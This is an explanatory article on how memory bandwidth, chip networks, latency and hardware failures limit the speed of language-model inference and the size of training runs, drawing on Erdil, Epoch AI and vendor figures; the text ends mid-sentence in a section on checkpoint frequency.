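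Speculative decoding, a method already in use, can produce several tokens at a time. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, reading its parameters only once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each drafted token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a draft of four yields on average (1 − 0.8⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about three tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token. Memory bandwidth still sets a minimum time for each pass of the large model, but a pass can now produce more than one token.

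### What speed costs

Up to these ceilings, speed depends mostly on how much is spent. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per hour for an H100, the 48 chips that run Llama 3.1 405B at its maximum of 122 tokens per second cost $96 per hour, or about $220 per million tokens with only one user. Eight chips shared by 58 people give each person 61 tokens per second, at $1.31 per million. Most of the difference in cost comes from reserving the 48 chips for one person, and they could serve more users with a small loss of speed.

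A small loss of speed can make the system much more efficient. In the analysis by Davies and colleagues, slowing each user of Llama 3 70B from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets the system do nearly 30 times as much work per watt. The gain is smaller for larger models and longer texts. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk on the same work, Sankaralingam says more generally that making each user wait 5% to 10% longer makes the system more than five times as efficient.

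Newer hardware has changed the trade-off between speed and throughput most at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* compares H100s with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 newer GPUs on one fast network. The rack delivers 20 times the throughput of the H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each gets 120.

Customers can now choose how long to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price page lists a million output tokens at $50 for the standard service, $100 for a fast mode and $25 for slower processing. These prices are only a rough guide to the underlying cost, because they also depend on what customers will pay.

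### Present speeds

The fastest services avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping the model in SRAM, a type of memory that sits on the same chip as the arithmetic units. SRAM is very fast but bulky, so an ordinary chip can hold little of it. The company Cerebras fits more by making one chip out of an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM and reads it at 21,000 terabytes per second, over 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth.

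OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the speed of the standard service. That implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The model is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras places consecutive groups of layers on separate wafers and passes only the intermediate results between them. Cerebras (2026) reports that the parameters and numerical precision are the same as in the standard service, so the extra speed doesn't come from a smaller or less precise model.

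Whole tasks sped up less than token generation did, with Cerebras finding that the fast version finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering work 5.6 times faster than the standard one. If generation ran 14 times faster throughout and everything else, such as waiting for tools, took as long as before, generation must have taken up about 88% of the original time. Because the other 12% would remain, even instant generation would make the tasks less than nine times faster.

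Cerebras also ran the model through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many academic subjects. The run took 11 hours and 11 minutes, compared with 78 hours and 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026). This is weaker evidence about hardware because the two runs used different models and agent software, and the test was the vendor's own. In May, an outside benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, measured Cerebras at 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. That was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU-based cloud service and 23 times as fast as the median one, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). The GPU services were therefore running at roughly 146 and 43 tokens per second, within the range expected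 from Erdil's model.

Smaller models are faster still. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 running on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 SRAM-based chips, Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token prompt. The speed was almost the same with a 10,000-token prompt. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of reasoning take about a second and a half.

In the Groq result, reading the parameters from memory is no longer the bottleneck. Nvidia lists each chip's memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, so the rack could read all 31 billion parameters in one or two microseconds, depending on their precision. A token takes about 290 microseconds. Nearly all of that time must go on other things, such as reading the cache, arithmetic and coordinating the chips. Nvidia's engineers concentrated on coordination. On most systems, a chip with data to send must first agree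 with the receiving chip on when to send it and over which link. The Groq rack's software plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock tick, so the chips can skip this step.

Ordinary GPUs have also become faster. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that GPT-6 Astra now runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, partly because OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips. OpenAI widened access to its Ultrafast modes in November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). The number of people who can use such speeds at once, however, depends on the world's total inference capacity.

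A better model can also save time on the same chips. On a test of everyday computer work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulated timings and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Whether machines think faster than people

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argues that comparing a GPU's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses is a misleading way to judge how fast machines think. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while synapses in the brain fire between one and 100 times, and people sometimes conclude from this that machines must think millions of times faster than humans.

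His main reason is that a GPU does almost nothing useful in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from even the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 such multiplications in sequence, so producing a token takes at least 20 milliseconds. That allows at most 50 tokens per second, which is not far from human reading speed.

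Erdil then puts the brain's total computing power at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate, and the computation needed by a leading model of the time at 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per token. The brain could therefore, in principle, run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which present models think faster than people, although they can do far more in parallel.

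The figure of 50 tokens per second is out of date. It was based on the assumption that providers would want to use each GPU efficiently, but some have since given up efficiency for speed or moved to other chips. GPT-5.6 Sol now takes as little as 1.3 milliseconds per token, and Gemma 4 takes 0.3. The point about clocks still holds, though. The WSE-3's clock ticks roughly 1.4 billion times per second, which is nearly two million ticks in the 1.3 milliseconds GPT-5.6 Sol takes to write a token.

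Clock speed is useful for comparing two versions of the same chip, but not for comparing a chip with a brain, since the two do completely different amounts of work per tick. In August 2026 Cerebras launched the CS-4, whose processors have the same number of transistors and cores and the same amount of memory as before. The Register concluded that the company had simply raised the clock from about 1.4 to 2.8 billion ticks per second, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Computing power and memory bandwidth both exactly doubled. The number of tokens per second each user can get from a wafer also doubled, but power consumption rose, according to Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports the company's figure of more than 4,400 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B,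 an open model from OpenAI.

Some of Erdil's critics replied that output per hour is a better measure. At 50 tokens per second and about ten tokens per line, a model writes 18,000 lines of code in an hour, far more than any programmer could. Erdil accepts that models write faster, but thinks the size of the gap matters. He estimates that a person types perhaps one word per second and a model writes 20. That twentyfold advantage is big, but tiny compared with a computer's advantage at multiplying numbers, which he puts at ten billion times or more.

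He also objects that measuring speed alone leaves out quality. Developers can always make a model faster by removing layers, but it will then write worse text. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4, but GPT-4 could solve harder problems. Similarly, around 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the best human players only if they had far more time, while Deep Blue, which competed with Garry Kasparov on equal terms, was a supercomputer.

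The fairest test is how long a person and a machine take to do the same task equally well, and the result depends heavily on the task. For a routine letter that either could write, a model running at 750 tokens per second produces over 500 words in the time a person types one word. Even without counting the person's thinking time, that gap is far larger than the one Erdil described. On the physics research problems, the best agents can keep up with experts, but the eight-hour limit makes it impossible to tell how much faster they are.

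So for tasks that models do well, the argument based on output per hour is correct, and Erdil's conclusion no longer holds. His warning about the argument based on clock speed still stands, because the measured advantage is a factor of tens or hundreds, far below the millions that clock speeds suggest.

### How fast future hardware could be

An engineer who works on inference chips also replied to Erdil, proposing that each connection in a neural network have its own multiplier, much as each synapse in the brain is a separate physical object. Such hardware could in principle run a brain-like network about a million times faster than the brain. He estimated that a 175-billion-parameter model would need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has.

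Erdil answered that signals would take too long to cross the chip. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, one for each synapse at the upper end of the usual estimates, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole chip could tick at most 300,000 times per second, far short of the billion or so that the proposal needs. The engineer replied that nobody would build it as one chip, and that thousands of smaller chips could each keep their own clock and pass results along with only a slight delay at each step. That seems right, but a model's layers would still have to run in order. The engineer also agreed that nobody would build such a machine soon, because the same silicon earns far more when it is used for slower chips that many users share.

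*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* makes a less extreme case. It starts from a test in which a 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, and suggests that engineers could eventually cut this to about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time between frames in a virtual-reality headset. They might shrink the model, have it compress its reasoning, build its parameters permanently into the chip's circuits, and run the chip much faster under heavy cooling. The essay argues persuasively that present speeds are far from any physical limit, but it does not measure the combined gain, and several of the steps could make the model worse.

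### Decisions with a physical deadline

These delays matter in driving because the car keeps moving while the machine reaches a decision. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car with a delay of 100 milliseconds travels three metres before it begins to respond.

The engineer who replied to Erdil estimated that a person takes about 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, including about 100 to send the signal to a limb. Drivers usually take a second or more to notice an unexpected hazard, recognise it and move a foot to the brake. The table compares these delays with the time a language model would need to write 500 tokens of reasoning, about a page of text.

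| Delay | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving computer | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Person expecting a signal | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Driver surprised by a hazard | 1 s or more | 30 m or more |
| 500 tokens at 3,431 per second | 0.15 s | 4 m |
| 500 tokens at 750 per second | 0.7 s | 20 m |
| 500 tokens at 33 per second | 15 s | 450 m |

At the highest speeds, a machine driving a car could write a page of reasoning and still brake before a person would. But those speeds require racks of equipment in a data centre. The car could send its camera images there over a mobile network, but this would add a delay, and the connection might fail when it is needed. The computer therefore has to be on board for urgent decisions, usually with a second one as a backup.

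On-board chips have much less power and memory bandwidth available than data-center chips. A car's computer might read 270 gigabytes per second from memory, about a twelfth of what an H100 can. At that rate, a model with 7 billion one-byte parameters takes at least 26 milliseconds per token. It could generate only three tokens in a tenth of a second, too few for even a short sentence of reasoning.

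Developers can get around this by using smaller models, having a model produce a whole series of movements in one pass instead of one token at a time, or keeping its reasoning short. In 2025 Nvidia reported that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that gives a brief explanation before planning its path, took 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests. That is several times faster than a surprised driver, but if a hazard appears just after the cameras take a picture, the car may not respond to it until the next decision. If the car makes its decisions one after another, the worst-case delay is nearly 200 milliseconds, or six metres of travel.

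Another approach is to combine a slow model with a fast one. The robot maker Figure did this in Helix, a system it introduced in 2025 for humanoid robots. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times per second. A second model, with 80 million parameters, uses the larger model's output and the camera images to control the robot's upper body 200 times per second. Both run on chips inside the robot.

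Control rates, like tokens per second across many users, measure throughput, so the robot can receive 200 commands per second and still take much longer than five milliseconds to rethink its plan. The small model can quickly correct a hand that is drifting off course, but a new instruction, such as to pick up a different object, has to go through the larger model first, which takes at least 110 to 140 milliseconds. Some robots plan a second's worth of movements at once and carry them out at 50 per second. Their motion may look smooth, but they can take up to a second to react unless they replan partway through.

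For some physical tasks, a quick response makes up for a lack of intelligence. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* points out that even a crude robotic hand can do impressive things if its controller reacts within milliseconds. With a high-speed camera, such a hand can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because the controller detects the opponent's move as it forms and responds in time. Faster processing eventually stops helping, because motors take time to move and cameras take time to gather light. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves about 33 milliseconds between them, however fast the processor is.

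Driving seems to be near that point already. A car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs 64 metres to stop from 30 metres per second once it starts braking, whether a human or a computer is driving. A computer's delay of 100 milliseconds before braking increases the total to 67 metres, and a human's delay of one second increases it to 94. Halving the computer's delay would save only 1.5 metres.

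A faster chip would probably help more by running a larger model within the same deadline. In 100 milliseconds, the car's computer in the example can read 27 gigabytes, enough for one pass through a model with 27 billion one-byte parameters. An H100 could read 335 gigabytes in that time, if its memory could hold that much. Hardware therefore limits decisions of this kind, since the machine can react sooner than a person only with a model small enough to be read from memory in time.

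## How chip and network speed limit training

A language model writes its answers one token at a time, but it can learn from millions of tokens at once, because its training text already exists. Training can therefore use far more chips than a single conversation can. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas to pretrain GPT-6 Astra, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.)

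Adding chips shortens a training run only while there is independent work to give them. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so two steps cannot run at the same time. Within a step, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. As in inference, the chips in a large enough group spend most of their time exchanging data. At some point, adding more chips would not finish the run any sooner.

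### Four ways to divide the work

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates where that point lies. It considers four ways of dividing a training run, which developers usually combine.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each group computes a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every parameter, and the groups then combine their gradients. Each group must receive about two numbers per parameter per step, however many groups there are. For Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, that comes to 1.6 terabytes per step.

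Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer across chips. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, so developers often keep it within a single server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different chips, as Cerebras does with its wafers. Passing results from one group to the next needs little bandwidth, but the later chips are idle until the first results reach them. To reduce the idle time, developers split the text for each training step into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. In a simple pipeline with P stages and m microbatches, the idle share is (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m). Eight stages are idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. A schedule published in 2024 can remove the idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage depends on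 and using them to fill the gaps.

Expert parallelism suits models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, and each token's intermediate results travel to the chips that hold the experts it uses.

### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is the text that the chips process in one training step. Doubling the batch lets twice as many chips work in parallel. If each step then improved the model twice as much, training would need only half as many steps.

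This is roughly what happens with small batches. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best way to change the parameters, much as a poll of 50 voters is a noisy estimate of an election result. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, adding text helps little. The critical batch size is the size at which the returns start to fall off quickly.

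In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B ÷ b)

where b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. When the two are equal, a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the computation buys only 1.8 times the progress.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because a poor model's mistakes show up in almost any text, but the mistakes a good model still makes take more text to find. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate is that the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of the computation in the run, so a run with a million times more computation could use batches only ten times larger.

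### The latency wall

If batches can't grow freely, a run needs a minimum number of steps, and each step takes a minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use these two minimums to find the largest run that could finish in three months with an unlimited supply of chips:

1. Their simplified model has 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications. Training goes through the layers forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the gradient, which makes 400 rounds of multiplication in sequence.
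2. Each round takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of this is the shortest time in which an A100 could complete even a tiny multiplication, and the rest is for exchanging results. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
4. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. Under the Chinchilla rule, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, a given amount of computation goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. The largest model that fits the rule has 440 trillion parameters.
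6. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run comes to 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This limit is called the latency wall. It does not depend on the chips' arithmetic speed, so chips with ten times the FLOP/s would not raise it. A training run of 10³² FLOP would take just over six months however many chips its developer had.

Training runs have so far stayed well short of this limit. When the 180-billion-parameter model Falcon was trained on A100 GPUs, a typical matrix multiplication took about a millisecond, over 200 times the minimum possible time.

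### Where efficiency falls first

Limited bandwidth makes a training run inefficient long before delays stop it from growing. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers. Halving n cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip spends a larger share of its time moving data.

An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs tables about 900 numbers wide to keep its arithmetic units busy. The links between servers are slower than memory, so a server needs much larger pieces of work than a chip does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a server with eight H100s has to hold a block of parameters about 26,000 numbers wide. Combining several kinds of parallelism keeps the pieces in a more efficient shape, but the pieces still become too small with enough chips.

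Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a fuller simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among GPUs. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that chips fall below 80% of the arithmetic rate a single GPU can sustain when the run exceeds 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a dense model, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model.

For models without experts, the older A100 has an efficiency limit of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than the H100's. A server of H100s does arithmetic about three times as fast as a server of A100s, but its network is only twice as fast, so it needs larger pieces of work to keep its chips in use. The H100 still trains a model faster, but the efficiency limit falls when arithmetic speed improves more than network speed.

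Adding chips beyond this limit still speeds up a run, but each added chip helps less. Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic in use, might fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then work at half the utilisation and finish the run in a quarter of the time.

The table gives the simulation's results for several improved versions of the H100, again for models without experts.

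| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100s with their usual links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Every link as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Delays cut to a tenth and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Shorter delays alone raise the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it twentyfold, because each change leaves the other bottleneck in place. Making both changes raises it 2,500-fold, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the combination may be unrealistic. They expect technology similar to today's to cut delays by a factor of about ten at most. Racks such as the GB300 NVL72 provide part of the increase in link speed.

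### How firm the limits are

The latency wall is very sensitive to a few assumptions. For models without experts, it follows the rule

largest run ∝ (batch size × run length ÷ (number of layers × delay))²

The square comes from the Chinchilla rule, which scales parameters in proportion to training tokens. Doubling the batch lets the model process twice as many tokens in the same time, so it can also have twice as many parameters, and the computation goes up fourfold. Halving the number of layers has the same effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their figures could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

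The calculation's assumption of 100 layers is a weak point, because the researchers found few good studies of how deep a large model needs to be. The rule of thumb they derived from DeepMind's data would give a model with 440 trillion parameters about 800 layers. They keep 100 because they expect batch size to grow at nearly the same rate as the number of layers, and only the ratio between the two affects the result.

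That expectation could easily be wrong. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the best batch size rises with about the cube root of computation. If so, the limit on efficient runs moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, and in the most favourable case the latency wall moves to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. A run that large would use more energy than the world uses in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

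DeepSeek's practice suggests that the main estimate is too low. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 61 layers and trained with batches of up to about 63 million tokens. Its ratio of batch size to layers is about 26 times the assumed one, which would raise the wall more than 600-fold for a model without experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, and the formula lowers the wall in proportion, so the net increase is nearly 40-fold.

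A 2024 Epoch AI analysis of what could stop training runs from growing put the limit at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Its agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph is weaker evidence than it seems, because the differences between their assumptions nearly cancel out. One of Epoch AI's calculations, which reaches 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, assumes batches 15 times larger and a run three times longer than theirs, but also over eight times as many layers and more than three times the delay per layer. Some limit of this kind must exist as long as training consists of steps and layers in sequence, but it could lie anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude.

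Both limits also assume that hardware never fails, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation leaves out some of the calculations that a real model performs. For both reasons, real runs would become inefficient somewhat earlier.

### How close present runs are

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly double Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the previous largest known run, xAI's Grok 4.

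The computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the rate between fourfold and sixfold. The number of years from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 until training reaches a given limit is ln(limit ÷ (9.4 × 10²⁶)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor).

| Yearly growth | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP | Time to 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 5.2 years |
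| 5-fold | 1.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 17 years |

At fivefold growth, the largest runs would start to lose efficiency in early 2028 and reach the latency wall in mid-2032. The last row uses the growth between Grok 4, released in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released 14 months later. Two models are weak evidence of a slowdown, especially because about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

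Cost may well stop this growth before latency does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic speed. At that rate, performing 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take 3.2 million H100s, about twice the capacity of the largest known data centre. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, and reaching the latency wall would take ten times as many FLOP. Chips have become cheaper since, but not nearly enough to make such a run affordable.

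The best models also don't always come from the largest training runs. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure covers every stage of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5. Even that is about a thirtieth of the computation at which the links between H100s begin to slow training.

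### Why runs cannot simply last longer

Both limits grow with the square of the training run's length, so a run of nine months instead of three would raise the efficient limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the latency wall to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

A long training run commits its developer to old chips and old methods. If a laboratory wants the best possible model on a certain date and starts t years beforehand, it gets t years of computation, but with the technology of t years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve about threefold and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold improvement. The value of the run is then proportional to t ÷ 4.05ᵗ. This is highest at t = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. By the same formula, an 18-month run would achieve hardly more than a three-month one.

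The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the best length for a training run. If they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, that length would fall to under six months.

The length of the longest training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth, and they will reach the efficiency limit sooner.

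Developers can ease this limit by adding new chips partway through a run, or by taking a finished model and continuing its pretraining with newer methods, which Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both doing. The computation already done then remains partly useful.

### Training at distant sites

A single site may not have enough electricity for the largest training runs, so developers may have to spread them over several sites. The sites can divide the work by data parallelism and exchange gradients only once per step instead of once per layer.

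The delay between sites does little to limit the size of a training run. In 2024, Epoch AI considered a loop of optical fibre 11,000 kilometres long, linking data centres across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and combining the gradients at each step takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could complete about 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

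Bandwidth is a bigger problem. Sending the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single 51.2-terabit-per-second switch, a leading product in 2024, would take about five seconds per training step. That would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 8 to 32 faster switches could connect each pair of sites, which would raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

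The sites could also communicate less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, it worked as well as ordinary training. If this worked for the 16-trillion-parameter model, the five-second exchange would add only about 10 milliseconds per step.

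The models in the first DiLoCo experiments had at most 400 million parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. In 2025 Douillard and colleagues described a version that sends the changes in parts, using fewer bits per number, while training continues. It cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100 for models with billions of parameters. Zachary Charles and colleagues found the same year that DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew, and that it worked well with larger batches. The second finding could matter as much as the saving in bandwidth, since larger batches raise all the limits described above.

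In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used the method outside the laboratory to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. The run showed that the method is practical over the internet, but it took only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of GPT-6 Astra's total, so it is weak evidence about the largest runs. Each copy of the model still has to go through its layers in order, however rarely the sites communicate.

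### When the model writes its own training text

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software reinforces whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training text one token at a time, so the memory and communication delays that slow its answers to users also slow its training. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 30,000 tokens takes ten minutes, and a thousand rounds of such attempts, one after another, take about a week. Adding chips allows more attempts per round but doesn't make the longest one finish sooner. Beyond a certain number, extra attempts also add little to each update, for the same reason that larger batches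 of text stop helping.

DeepSeek published unusually full figures for the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model it described in 2025. The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs and updated the parameters 10,400 times. The model produced 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 updates, so there were 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. Late in the run, a single attempt could be 65,536 tokens long, and writing that many tokens in 18 minutes requires about 60 tokens per second. Many GPU services generate text at around that speed, so the longest attempts may well have determined how long each round took, although each round also included marking the attempts and updating the model.

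Developers can keep the chips busier by overlapping rounds. In AReaL, a system that Wei Fu and colleagues published in 2025, some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others update the model, so none of them has to wait for the slowest attempt. In the best case, this more than doubled training speed on the same number of GPUs. However, the model learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which can make training less stable if that version is too far out of date.

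Overlapping rounds also work well when computers are far apart. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, Prime Intellect had computers around the world generate the attempts. The only large transfers over the internet were the finished attempts these computers sent and the updated parameters they received.

Generation speed matters more when tasks are longer. Most problems in the physics test have a time limit of eight hours. If every attempt took that long, a thousand consecutive rounds would take 333 days, longer than the best length for an entire training run. A 5.6-fold speed-up, like the one Cerebras measured on professional tasks, would cut that to about 60 days.

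## Hardware failures that stop the work

Estimates of how large a training run could grow usually assume that the hardware never fails, but in a large cluster some part fails every few hours or even every few minutes. In synchronous training, one failure usually stops the whole run until the operators replace the faulty part and restart from a checkpoint.

### Why rare failures become constant

An H100 in a training cluster fails about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (Erben and Erdil, 2024). If chips fail independently, their failure rates add up, so a cluster's mean time between failures is 50,000 hours divided by the number of chips. That is about 3 hours for 16,384 chips, 30 minutes for 100,000, and 3 minutes for a million. One chip has a 97% chance of running for 54 days without failing, but a cluster of 100,000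 has about a one-in-seven chance of running for an hour without a failure.

The 50,000-hour figure comes from the training of Llama 3 405B, which Meta ran on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unplanned. That is one unplanned interruption per 51,000 chip-hours or so (16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419), including those caused by software. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so hardware alone stopped the work once in roughly 65,000 chip-hours.

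Even so, effective training time stayed above 90%. Each interruption must therefore have cost less than 17 minutes on average.

### What fails

Meta has since published a similar record for a run on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
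| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication between chips timing out | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Wrong numerical results, including silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
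| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| All other causes | 20 | 2.9% |

The run had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as H100 servers usually do, that is one interruption per 83,000 chip-hours, a rate about 40% lower than in the Llama 3 run.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in faulty GPUs. They caused 30.1% of Llama 3's interruptions, and memory caused 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Memory was the top cause by the later run, mainly because other failures had become rarer. Memory failures per chip-hour fell to about four-fifths of their earlier rate, while failures from faulty GPUs fell to about a seventh. Meta attributes the improvement to its work on specific faults and its policy of quickly removing GPUs that malfunction.

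Removing bad machines helps so much because failures are concentrated in a few machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup, covers a cluster of 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. When a large job ran without a particular server, often because operators had deliberately kept it out, the missing server was one of the same three more than half the time. A cluster's failure rate therefore partly reflects how well its operators run it.

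### How often to save a checkpoint

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys, but the chips may have to pause while they save it. Epoch AI models this trade-off with four quantities: the time c to save a checkpoint, the time t between checkpoints, the number of chips g, and the failure rate λ of each chip. The share of time lost is

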